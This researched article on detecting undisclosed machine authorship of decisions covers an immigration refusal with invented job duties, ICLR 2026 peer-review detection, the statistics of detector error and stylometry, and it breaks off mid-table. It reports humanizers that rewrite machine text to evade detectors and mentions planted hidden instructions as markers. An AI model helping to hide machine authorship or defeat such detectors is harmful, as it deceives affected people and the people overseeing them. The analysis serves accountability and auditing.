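# Detecting undisclosed machine authorship of decisions

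## What a decision can reveal about who or what made it

Governments, courts, insurers and employers usually give written reasons for their decisions about people. A machine may have written those reasons, chosen the outcome, or both, without anyone saying so. Detecting undisclosed machine authorship means trying to find this out from the decisions themselves. The problem took its present form after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and fluent official prose became easy to produce. Software that scores and sorts applications is older, and it can work without producing any text. The affected person usually has only a single letter as evidence. An auditor, who may be a regulator, a researcher, a journalist or a court's expert, can compare many decisions and sometimes see internal records.

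Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, received such a letter in February 2026. She was working at McMaster University in Canada and had applied for permanent residence. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused her application, saying her job duties did not match the work experience she claimed. *When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026), following the Toronto Star's original report, lists the duties IRCC attributed to her as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming. Adé had never done this work or claimed to.

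In a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter, IRCC acknowledged that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, according to the Star's report, which is quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. IRCC added that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had neither made nor recommended a decision. Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports that the department later repeated that a human officer had made the decision. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, replied that he "would love to see what the officer saw". He asked for reconsideration, and IRCC reopened the file.

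Without the disclaimer, Adé would have had to work out from the robot panels alone whether a machine had refused her.

### Reasons, outcome and review

"Did a machine refuse her?" combines three questions: who or what wrote the reasons in the letter, who or what chose to refuse, and whether an officer properly checked the result before it went out. The answers can differ within a single decision, so anyone claiming machine authorship needs to specify whether they mean the reasons or the outcome.

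In a British tax case, a human made the decision with a machine's help on the text. Judge Christopher McNall ruled on a dispute about disclosing documents in the First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) and added remarks on his own use of AI. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reports his explanation that the matter suited AI because he was deciding it on written submissions, without a hearing, and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. A detector that flagged a passage of the ruling might well be right about the wording, but the decision would still be McNall's.

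In Australia's aged-care system, a person can write the letter for a decision that software made. Since July 2024 the government has used a software tool to assess funding packages for older people, and the Human Technology Institute notes, in a submission on a disability-insurance bill, that human assessors must accept whatever outcome the tool generates. If an assessor typed the accompanying letter, or signed a template that a colleague wrote years ago, a test of the wording would correctly find that no machine wrote it.

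Human review is a separate question, which depends on what the reviewer was able to do. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that a computer program would generate support plans for people in the national disability scheme, and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. The scheme's agency maintains that trained staff approve the plans. Barrett, in *AI in the NDIS*, reduces the dispute to whether a person can "change the number", which remains an open question while the new assessments, now due in April 2027, are tested. Staff may have the power to approve a number without the power to change it. Meaningful human review requires a person with the time, information and authority to reach a different result, and courts and regulators have their own tests for each.

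A machine can spoil the information behind a decision without writing or making the decision. In Britain, the Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide the claims. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that claimants do not learn of this, and that the Home Office's experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. In the department's own pilot, 9% of the summaries were so inaccurate or incomplete that it had to remove them. If a caseworker relies on a bad summary, the claimant may lose because of something the machine left out. A strict definition of machine authorship would not cover this case, because the caseworker still writes the reasons and chooses the outcome.

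Something similar may have happened to Adé. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister from the same month, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools to support decisions on applications. It also lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies the department uses. If a model summarised her file wrongly and an officer decided from the summary, then a human refused her but a machine supplied the false duties. The department could then defend most of its disclaimer, though hardly the part about verification. This is a guess, and the department holds the records that would settle it.

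### Who can see what

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares what IRCC discloses about another of its systems with what applicants wrote about their cases on Reddit. The system sorts visitor visa applications into tiers by complexity and automatically approves the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. Officers make all the refusals. In its impact assessment, the department describes audit trails, change logs and a record of each time an officer overrides the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. Applicants see an approval, a refusal or a delay. One poster described a friend who was refused for insufficient assets despite having C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada. Posters compare bank balances to try to work out the hidden criteria.

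Applicants who request their files may not learn whether a machine was involved. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says the records applicants can obtain contain no simple notation of whether automated sorting played a role. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, had seen the language of risk indicators in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. According to Das and colleagues, the department told the assessors that officers never learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis of a file. If so, even an honest officer could not tell an applicant how the system had assessed the case.

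An auditor with thousands of published decisions can count repeated sentences, compare one year with another, and check whether similar cases get similar results. Courts publish many of their rulings, but visa officers and insurers mostly write to one person at a time. An outsider therefore has to collect their letters from recipients, and those who come forward will tend to be the ones who lost. Neither the published rulings nor the collected letters include drafts or show how long anyone had a file open.

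Internal logs can show these things directly, but obtaining them can take a lawsuit. Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in British claims for research tax relief, noticed that rejection letters from the tax authority, HMRC, had oddly uniform wording, and suspected AI. He filed a freedom of information request in December 2023. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that HMRC first confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it, then said it would neither confirm nor deny using AI. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI* reports that in 2025, more than a year and a half after the request, a tribunal ordered HMRC to answer, but only with a yes or a no.

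### The traces a machine may leave

Most people think of wording first, since language models favour certain words and constructions. Two techniques are meant to detect these: AI-text detectors, which are programs that estimate from wording alone whether a model produced a text, and stylometry, which measures habits of writing such as the frequency of common words. Factual errors, like Adé's robot panels, are another trace. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which the error was a "phantom" citation, used in a decision to take away a man's refugee status. Elsbury noticed repetition across letters. Outcomes can also form a statistical signature, a pattern that is visible only across many decisions and more likely if a machine made them, such as approvals that stop at one exact score. Timing can be suspicious too. The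 lawyer Mario Bellissimo told Daily Hive about refusal reasons that had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. Finally, someone can add a planted marker to the input in advance, which is a hidden instruction or phrase that shows up in the output if a language model processed it.

Almost all of these signs have innocent explanations. An officer with two files open can put an electrician's duties in a scientist's letter. People type templates and reuse them for decades, and a rigid rulebook makes human decisions look mechanical. A database may stamp a whole batch of records with one time. The planted marker is harder to explain away, but it shows only that a model processed the document, not that the model chose the outcome.

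The traces are also evidence about different parts of the decision. Wording is evidence about who wrote the reasons, and patterns of outcomes are evidence about who made the choice. Timing is mainly evidence about review. For example, an officer who had eleven seconds with a forty-page file did not read it, regardless of who wrote the refusal.

### How much a flag is worth

Any of these tests can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the test wrongly flags as machine-made, and the false negative rate is the share of machine-made items that it fails to flag. A detector typically gives each text a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold for flagging a text. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more machine text through (Jabarian and Imas, 2025, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*).

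The probability that a machine wrote a flagged letter depends on the base rate, which is the share of all tested items that are machine-made. Suppose a machine wrote the reasons in 2% of 10,000 decisions, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 machine-written decisions and 49 of the 9,800 human-written ones, so 79% of its 229 flags are correct.

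The detector classifies 99.3% of the 10,000 decisions correctly, but about one in five of its flags falls on a decision made by a human. Because machines made only 2% of the decisions, a detector that never flagged anything would be correct 98% of the time. If machines had made 10% of them, the same detector would produce 900 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, so 95% of its flags would be right.

The test flags 90% of machine-written decisions and 0.5% of human-written ones, so a flag is 180 times as likely on a machine-written decision. Before the test, the odds that a given decision was machine-written were 1 to 49. A flag raises them to 180 to 49, which is the same 79% probability as before. The recipient of a single letter seldom knows the starting odds, and if the office uses no language model, every flag is wrong.

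The recipient also doesn't know the false positive rate for letters of that kind. Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open-source program on 1,992 human-written passages and on machine-written counterparts. The genres were news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of review, with no refusal letters. The best detector, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than 1% of the human passages in any genre. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the human-written Amazon reviews, which average about 80 words, and 1% or less of the other human passages. The open-source program flagged between 31% and 78%, depending on the genre. These figures are somewhat flattering, because Jabarian and Imas tuned each threshold on the same passages they then scored.

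A detector's false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set an open detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human writing in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, almost none of which a language model could have written. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. Official letters consist largely of template text, so they may trigger it too. The table uses the 4.5% rate in the worked example.

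| Base rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 79% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 900 | 45 | 95% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 180 | 441 | 29% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 900 | 405 | 69% |

Better detectors exist. Visokay and colleagues also ran the commercial Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. If that error rate held for refusal letters, the worked example would contain about one wrong flag, and the base rate would hardly matter, but somebody would have to test the detector on refusal letters first. A court may insist on such a test, because American federal judges weigh a technique's known or potential error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence (Mikros 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*).

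Many detectors report a percentage instead of a simple flag, which tends to make matters worse. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" could mean. It might be the probability that a machine wrote the text, the fraction of sentences that look machine-like, a ranking against some reference collection, or a raw score presented as a percentage. Readers assume it is the first, which would require an assumption about the base rate. Schnell also shows that certainty is possible only if no human could have written the text. That condition is absurd for a stock refusal sentence, which a human probably wrote originally.

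Correctly flagging a text as machine-written does not establish who made the decision it records. Schnell distinguishes between whether a text resembles machine writing, whether a machine produced it, and what a particular person did and whether they broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. In Adé's case, proof that a model wrote the whole letter would not show whether an officer had already decided to refuse.

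### Why it is easier to estimate a share

An auditor who wants to know how many letters a machine wrote does not need any particular flag to be right. In the worked example the detector flags 2.29% of all decisions. Those flags consist of 90% of the machine-written decisions plus 0.5% of the others, so the auditor can solve for the unknown share:

share = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

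The estimate is 1.79 divided by 89.5, or 2%. With 10,000 decisions, chance alone moves it by about a third of a percentage point in either direction. The calculation corrects for the 49 wrong flags, but the auditor still cannot tell which ones they are.

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages, combining two detectors and letting the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They calculated the false positive rate from pages dated before 2022. An auditor of an immigration office could do the same with refusals from 2019, but an applicant who has only one letter cannot.

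*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) took this approach with university applications from before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled those essays "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when its "mixed" label also counted as a positive, which is a problem because an officer who edits a machine's draft produces mixed text. The rates rose again when counted per applicant instead of per essay, because each applicant submits several essays. False positives would accumulate in the same way for an official under suspicion. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, an officer who wrote 500 letters unaided has a 92% chance of at least one flag, if the errors are independent.

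False negatives are harder to measure. The admissions researchers could not estimate them because they had no way of knowing which applicants had used AI. Visokay and colleagues used collections of text whose origin was known and left out any that the detector had been trained on. If they had included those collections, the open detector would have appeared to catch 89.9% of fully machine-written English text instead of 72.5%, and they would have understated the machine-written share by roughly a fifth.

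An error in the assumed false positive rate distorts the estimate more when the base rate is low. If the true false positive rate in the worked example were 2.29% instead of 0.5%, 10,000 human-written decisions would be expected to produce all 229 flags, and the estimate that 2% were machine-written would be wrong. An office could cause this error innocently by adopting a new letter template after 2022, because the auditor could no longer use its old letters to measure how often the detector errs on the new ones. The auditor would then need letters on the new template that a person is known to have written, and would most likely find them in the office's internal records.

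## AI-text detectors on the ICLR 2026 peer reviews

Outsiders can rarely read the reasons for large numbers of decisions, but scientific peer review is sometimes an exception. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences for AI research, about four researchers review each paper. Each gives a score and written reasons, and an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* reports 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, and 5,355 accepted papers.

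ICLR's *Policies on Large Language Model Usage at ICLR 2026* required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model. Reviewers could use one to improve grammar and clarity, but those who generated a whole review risked breaching the code of ethics, partly because authors submit their papers in confidence. ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can run a detector on all of them. Researchers can also run it on reviews from before ChatGPT to measure its false positive rate on the same kind of text.

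### The scan and the chairs' response

In November 2025 authors began complaining that machines had written their reviews. One described a reviewer who had asked 40 AI-generated questions. The company Pangram then downloaded the reviews and tested them with its detector of the same name. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company flagged 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found some machine involvement in more than half.

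Emi used EditLens, a Pangram model that sorts text into five categories, from fully human through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. As a check, Emi ran it on the ICLR reviews from 2022. It labeled none of these human reviews fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 heavily AI-edited. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly flag only about eight of the 2026 reviews.

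Pangram ran this check on its own product. Emi acknowledges that the company had trained on some older conference papers, and if it had also trained on old reviews, the check would make the product look more accurate than it is. A bigger problem is that almost nobody was polishing reviews with a language model in 2022, so the old reviews cannot show how often EditLens mistakes a polished human review for a machine-written one.

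Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared Pangram's labels with authors' complaints. They searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. Authors often had concrete evidence against the 50, such as invented references, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT. The accusations against the other eight were vague.

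The agreement is encouraging, but the complaints may not be independent of the labels. Pangram put its results online while authors and reviewers were still discussing the papers, so some authors may have looked up the labels on their papers' reviews before complaining. The complaints also provide little evidence about wrongly flagged reviews that no author questioned.

Detectors flag the wording of a review, which doesn't establish who chose its score. Emi argues that models were choosing scores too, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, while reviewers who used AI only to polish their prose should score like everyone else. Baumann and colleagues found some support for this when they had two models review 60 of the papers. The models gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the conference's reviewers. But generous or hurried reviewers may be more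 likely to use a model, which would produce the same link between AI involvement and higher scores even if they chose every score themselves.

In *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected, but left it to area chairs to identify such reviews. The program chairs ran two detectors on every review to decide which ones deserved a closer look. When both detectors classed a review as entirely machine-generated, the program chairs notified the area chair and asked them to consider this as one aspect of the review's quality, as they would with a suspiciously short review.

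The chairs did not automatically penalize reviewers whose reviews were flagged, because they considered detectors far from perfect and did not want to punish a reviewer who had used a model to write up a sound judgement. ICLR does remove reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly report for poor work, so in practice the chairs enforced quality more than disclosure.

Requiring two detectors to flag a review reduces false positives, though perhaps less than one might hope. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews and their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000. But detectors trained on similar text tend to err on the same reviews, which moves the rate closer to 1 in 100. The rule also misses every machine-written review that either detector fails to flag.

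For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who generate or edit any part of a review with a model to also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between the original assessment and the final review counts as misrepresentation.

### How detectors score a text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A detector can run an existing passage through a model and record how probable each actual token was. Perplexity summarises the result for a passage of n tokens:

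perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their perplexity is 2.8. Replacing the last word with one of probability 1/1,000 raises the perplexity to 11.2. Models tend to choose words they rate as likely, so low perplexity suggests machine text. Some detectors also use "burstiness", which is how much the surprise varies across the passage.

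People also write predictable sentences, such as "We regret to inform you", which has low perplexity whether a person or a model writes it. Machine text can also have high perplexity if someone asked the model to write about something odd.

*DetectGPT* (2023) deals with this by comparing a passage with altered versions of itself. As *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) sets out the procedure, one model makes slight rewrites of the passage, another computes the log probability of the original and of each rewrite, and the detector compares them:

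curvature = log p(original) − average log p(rewrites)

A machine-written passage tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable. For example, a passage with a log-probability of −210 whose rewrites average −225 scores 15. A human passage at −260 might have rewrites averaging −262, a score of only 2, because some of the changes make it more probable. DetectGPT has to rewrite and score each passage many times. Fast-DetectGPT avoids most of this work by sampling alternative tokens at each position.

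Binoculars, another detector, corrects for odd subject matter with a ratio. *DACTYL* (2025) calls the difficulty the "capybara" problem: a prompt that strings together words which rarely occur together can make the model's answer look surprising, and therefore human. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) introduces a second quantity, cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another model. On a logarithmic scale:

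Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Suppose a machine-written passage about a capybara and a human-written one about the weather both have a log-perplexity of 3. If the log cross-perplexity is 4 for the capybara passage and 3 for the weather passage, their scores are 0.75 and 1. The capybara passage is more suspicious because its words are less surprising than one would expect from the context.

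The leading commercial detectors rely more on examples. A developer collects texts of known origin and trains a neural network to distinguish human from machine writing, without specifying which features it should use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three detectors in 2026, describes Pangram and Originality.ai as trained classifiers of this kind and GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's developers also use "hard-negative mining", which means finding human texts that the detector wrongly flags and training it on them.

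Training can make a detector accurate, but a person accused on the basis of its output still has little evidence to contest. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, whereas an AI-text detector gives only a label and a score.

Trained detectors catch far more machine-written peer reviews than untrained ones. In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) collected 3,065 human reviews of 800 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences in 2021 and 2022. They had language models write new reviews of the same papers and polish the human ones. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, the untrained detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT each caught only 6% of the machine-written reviews, while the trained detector EditLens caught 96%.

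Duarte and colleagues' own detector, Sem-Detect, caught 97%. It uses wording and also compares a review's claims with those in reference reviews of the same paper by several models. Different models tend to raise the same points. On a similarity scale up to 1, the median match with the reference reviews was about 0.73 for machine-written reviews and 0.64 for human ones, and polishing hardly changed the human figure. Unlike a detector that uses wording alone, Sem-Detect can therefore give some indication of whether the judgement itself came from a machine.

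### Estimating how many reviews machines wrote

Researchers estimated the machine-written share of peer reviews before they could reliably judge single reviews. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues treated a collection of reviews as a mixture of human and machine text. They measured how often words occur in each kind of text, then looked for the machine share that made the words in the collection most probable.

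Suppose "commendable" appears in 1% of human reviews and 11% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 2.5% of this year's reviews, the machine-written share is (2.5 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 15%. An auditor would correct a detector's flags in the same way. Combining many words makes the estimate steadier. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) gives Liang and colleagues' estimate for the peer reviews they studied as 6.5% to 16.9% of the text.

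The same correction works on Pangram's 21%, but the result depends on the assumed error rates. Duarte and colleagues report that EditLens detects 95.6% of machine-written reviews at a false positive rate of 1%, and 60.6% at 0.1%. The first pair of rates gives (21 − 1) ÷ (95.6 − 1), or about 21%, and the second gives (21 − 0.1) ÷ (60.6 − 0.1), or about 35%. Pangram set its own threshold, which may not match either, and the 60.6% is uncertain by about 16 points. If EditLens errs only by missing machine-written reviews, the 21% may be too low.

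The correction assumes that every review is written by either a human or a machine, but many ICLR reviewers had a model polish their text. Duarte and colleagues ran both detectors on the reviews of about 600 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers and got very different results.

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, polished by AI | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

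If Sem-Detect were right and EditLens's extra flags all fell on polished reviews, EditLens would have mislabelled nearly a third of the polished reviews. But when Duarte and colleagues tested Sem-Detect on unfamiliar models and prompts, it caught only 65% of the machine-written reviews and tended to class the rest as polished. Correcting for those misses by dividing Sem-Detect's 5% estimate by 0.65 gives about 8%, still a third of the EditLens figure.

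Nobody knows for certain which reviews a model wrote, and the 2022 reviews cannot be used to find out. There is good evidence that machine wording became common. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), a classifier trained on 2021 reviews also flagged a larger share of ICLR reviews each year from 2022 to 2025. How many reviewers left the judgement to a model is much less certain, and that number matters most to an author whose paper ICLR rejected.

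### Independent tests of accuracy

Several groups that don't sell detectors have tested the commercial ones. Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detectors' false positive rates were mostly 1% or lower. Pangram missed at most 2% of machine text in any genre, Originality.ai at most 5% and GPTZero at most 7%. The figures for the 2022 ICLR reviews are Pangram's own. Baumann and colleagues credit Jabarian and Imas with checking those reviews too, but the texts Jabarian and Imas tested included no peer reviews.

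Epoch AI's test used newer models and a harder task. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words that 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. Three models from 2026 wrote 297 passages from a simple prompt and another 297 imitating the individual authors.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
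| Text from a simple prompt missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Two of the detectors made no errors on the 495 human passages, but a detector with a false positive rate of up to about 0.6% could also make none in a sample that size. The sample is also less informative than 495 passages by different people would be, because each author contributed five. Originality.ai's errors were mostly on fiction, where it wrongly flagged 16 of 165 passages.

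Pangram's misses were concentrated in science. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote in imitation of an author, but only one of the 99 imitations of fiction. Epoch counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

Detectors can also flag human writing that a model has only lightly edited. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half of them from before ChatGPT. They had a model lightly rewrite each abstract, then ran Pangram and GPTZero on the originals and the rewrites. Neither detector flagged any of the pre-ChatGPT originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten pre-ChatGPT abstracts and 80% of the rewritten recent ones,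 and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

Karr and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that detectors punish honest editing, because their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. The detectors correctly flag the resulting wording as a model's, but it is a mistake to treat the flag as proof that the author did not do the thinking. An official who writes out the reasons for a refusal and has a model tidy them could face the same accusation as one who let the model decide.

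Pangram also flagged 15% of the recent originals, from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues attribute some of the difference to vocabulary, since long and academic words were associated with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any older abstract in the four fields, so it seems at least as likely that recent authors in theology and political science used AI more.

Detectors do worst against humanizers, programs that rewrite machine text so that detectors will class it as human. In Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed about half or more of the humanized text in most genres, Originality.ai missed between about 5% and 21%, and Pangram caught nearly all the longer passages. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the machine-written abstracts, so a detector's record against one humanizer is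 evidently a poor guide to how it will do against another.

Humanizers may also leave traces by changing details in the text. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, checked whether 11 commercial humanizers changed numbers, names and quotations. Each tool altered or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the changes were harmless rewordings of quoted phrases, but ten of the tools changed a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. An applicant would find it easier to prove that a refusal letter changed a date or bank balance than that a machine worded it.

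### Writers working in a second language

Early detectors often mistakenly flagged writing by people who had learned English as a second language. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to Mikros.

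The cause appears to have been low perplexity. Writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers a text's perplexity, and the essays that all seven detectors flagged had especially low perplexity. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified theirs.

Text written in a second language does not necessarily have low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that Czech essays by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers.

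Current commercial detectors seem to have reduced the bias, at least on longer texts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used GPTZero on essays of 250 to 500 words and found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But these people were applying to a competitive American master's programme, and most of them probably wrote better English than the average TOEFL candidate. ICLR's reviewers also come from many countries, and Pangram classed none of their 2022 reviews as fully AI-generated.

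Detectors' results are more doubtful on short texts. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts below its suggested minimum of 300 words. Some people worry that detectors also misjudge autistic writers, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes the existing evidence as anecdotal. When detectors are used on official decisions, the official who wrote the letter is at risk of a false accusation, and may well be working in a second language at an overseas visa office.

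### A theoretical limit, and why more text helps

In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues derived a limit on every possible detector, based on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

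Applying this limit at every threshold gives a ceiling on AUROC, a common measure of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models learned to write more like people, but this has not yet happened for text from simple prompts. Epoch's results on such passages require a TV close to 1 for 500 words of ordinary prose. The results on imitations and humanized text suggest that TV can be much lower when somebody steers the wording.

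Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough samples. If n independent texts all come from the same source, the distance between the two possible collections satisfies:

TV for n texts ≥ 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2)

If the TV for one text is 0.2, the TV for 100 texts is at least 0.87. Some test of all 100 texts together would therefore have a detection rate at least 87 percentage points above its false positive rate, though the inequality does not provide a method for building that test.

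An auditor with 100 letters from one office can benefit from this if the letters are independent and all come from the same source. An office may use a model for only some of its letters, which weakens the evidence from the collection. Letters that repeat the same paragraph are not independent. A sentence that people and machines reproduce identically has a TV of 0, so a thousand copies of it provide no more evidence than one.

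### From peer reviews to decision letters

ICLR reviews suit detectors better than most official letters. The reviews that Pangram flagged as fully AI-generated averaged 507 words and the others averaged 424, and reviewers composed most of that text freely. A refusal letter may contain two sentences about the applicant and a page of template wording. Mikros warns that detectors perform poorly when segments are short, when human and machine passages alternate, or when a person has edited the machine's sentences. A letter that combines a template with a model's draft and an officer's corrections could meet all three conditions.

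The best detectors can work on short passages. When Jabarian and Imas tested passages of under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5% in any genre. Pangram missed few of the machine-written reviews and blog posts. It missed 22% of one model's news passages and GPTZero missed 44% of them, but only a handful of the short passages were news. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the short passages.

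Formality may be the greater difficulty. In the closest test to an official letter, Wang and colleagues took 92 passages of 80 to 300 words from American federal agencies and had language models rewrite them. On the passages rewritten by models from 2026, the two perplexity-based detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39. This is worse than chance, so the detectors usually rated the agencies' own prose as more machine-like than the rewrites. An applicant who pasted a refusal into a free detector of this type could easily get a confident wrong answer.

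A general-purpose decision model called Jev did much better when Wang and colleagues asked it who had produced each text. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the machine rewrites and 0.86 after a humanizer had reworked them. But at its natural threshold of 50%, it also classified 24% of the human originals as machine-written. Raising the threshold until it wrongly flagged only 5% of the originals reduced its detection rate to 73%, and Wang and colleagues had to use the test passages themselves to find that threshold. They had also told the rewriting models to use a stereotypically machine-like style, so ordinary official drafts could be harder to detect.

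Wang and colleagues did not test Pangram or GPTZero on the federal passages, and those detectors may well do better. Epoch's results give some reason for caution, because all three commercial detectors it tested missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations. An office that has a model follow its house style is asking for a similar kind of imitation, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

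Sem-Detect's approach could in principle carry over to decisions. An auditor with access to the applicants' files could have several models decide the same cases and check whether the official reasons resemble the models' more closely than an officer's normally would. This test may work less well on decisions, though. Human reviewers can be identified partly because they raise points that the models do not, but two officers who apply the same visa rule to the same bank statement should give the same reason, and a machine should give it too.

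## Stylometry of judicial opinions and parliamentary texts

An AI-text detector compares a letter with machine writing in general. Stylometry can compare it with earlier writing by the same official or office to look for a change in style. Scholars developed the method to settle disputes over which person wrote a text. They have since used it to look for the work of law clerks in judges' opinions and of language models in parliamentary texts.

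### Measuring the distance between texts

Much of a text's vocabulary depends on its subject. A ruling about the sale of a racehorse will contain "horse" whoever writes it. Stylometry therefore relies heavily on function words such as "the", "which" and "but", which occur in texts on any subject and which writers choose mostly without thinking. In 1964 Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used such words to study the Federalist Papers, essays defending the new US Constitution, and concluded that James Madison, not Alexander Hamilton, had probably written those whose authorship was disputed.

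A standard measure of distance is Burrows's Delta, which Mikros describes in a review of the field. It uses z-scores, which express how many standard deviations a word's frequency lies above or below its average in a reference collection:

Delta = average, over the chosen words, of |z in the new text − z in the earlier texts|

Suppose an auditor has refusal letters from many officers and doubts that the officer who signed a new letter wrote it. The auditor uses a language model to write letters about similar cases for comparison. The table gives invented frequencies for three words, with z-scores in brackets.

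| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Officer's earlier letters | Model's letters | New letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% (0.5) | 6.5% (+1) | 5.5% (−1) | 5.75% (−0.5) |
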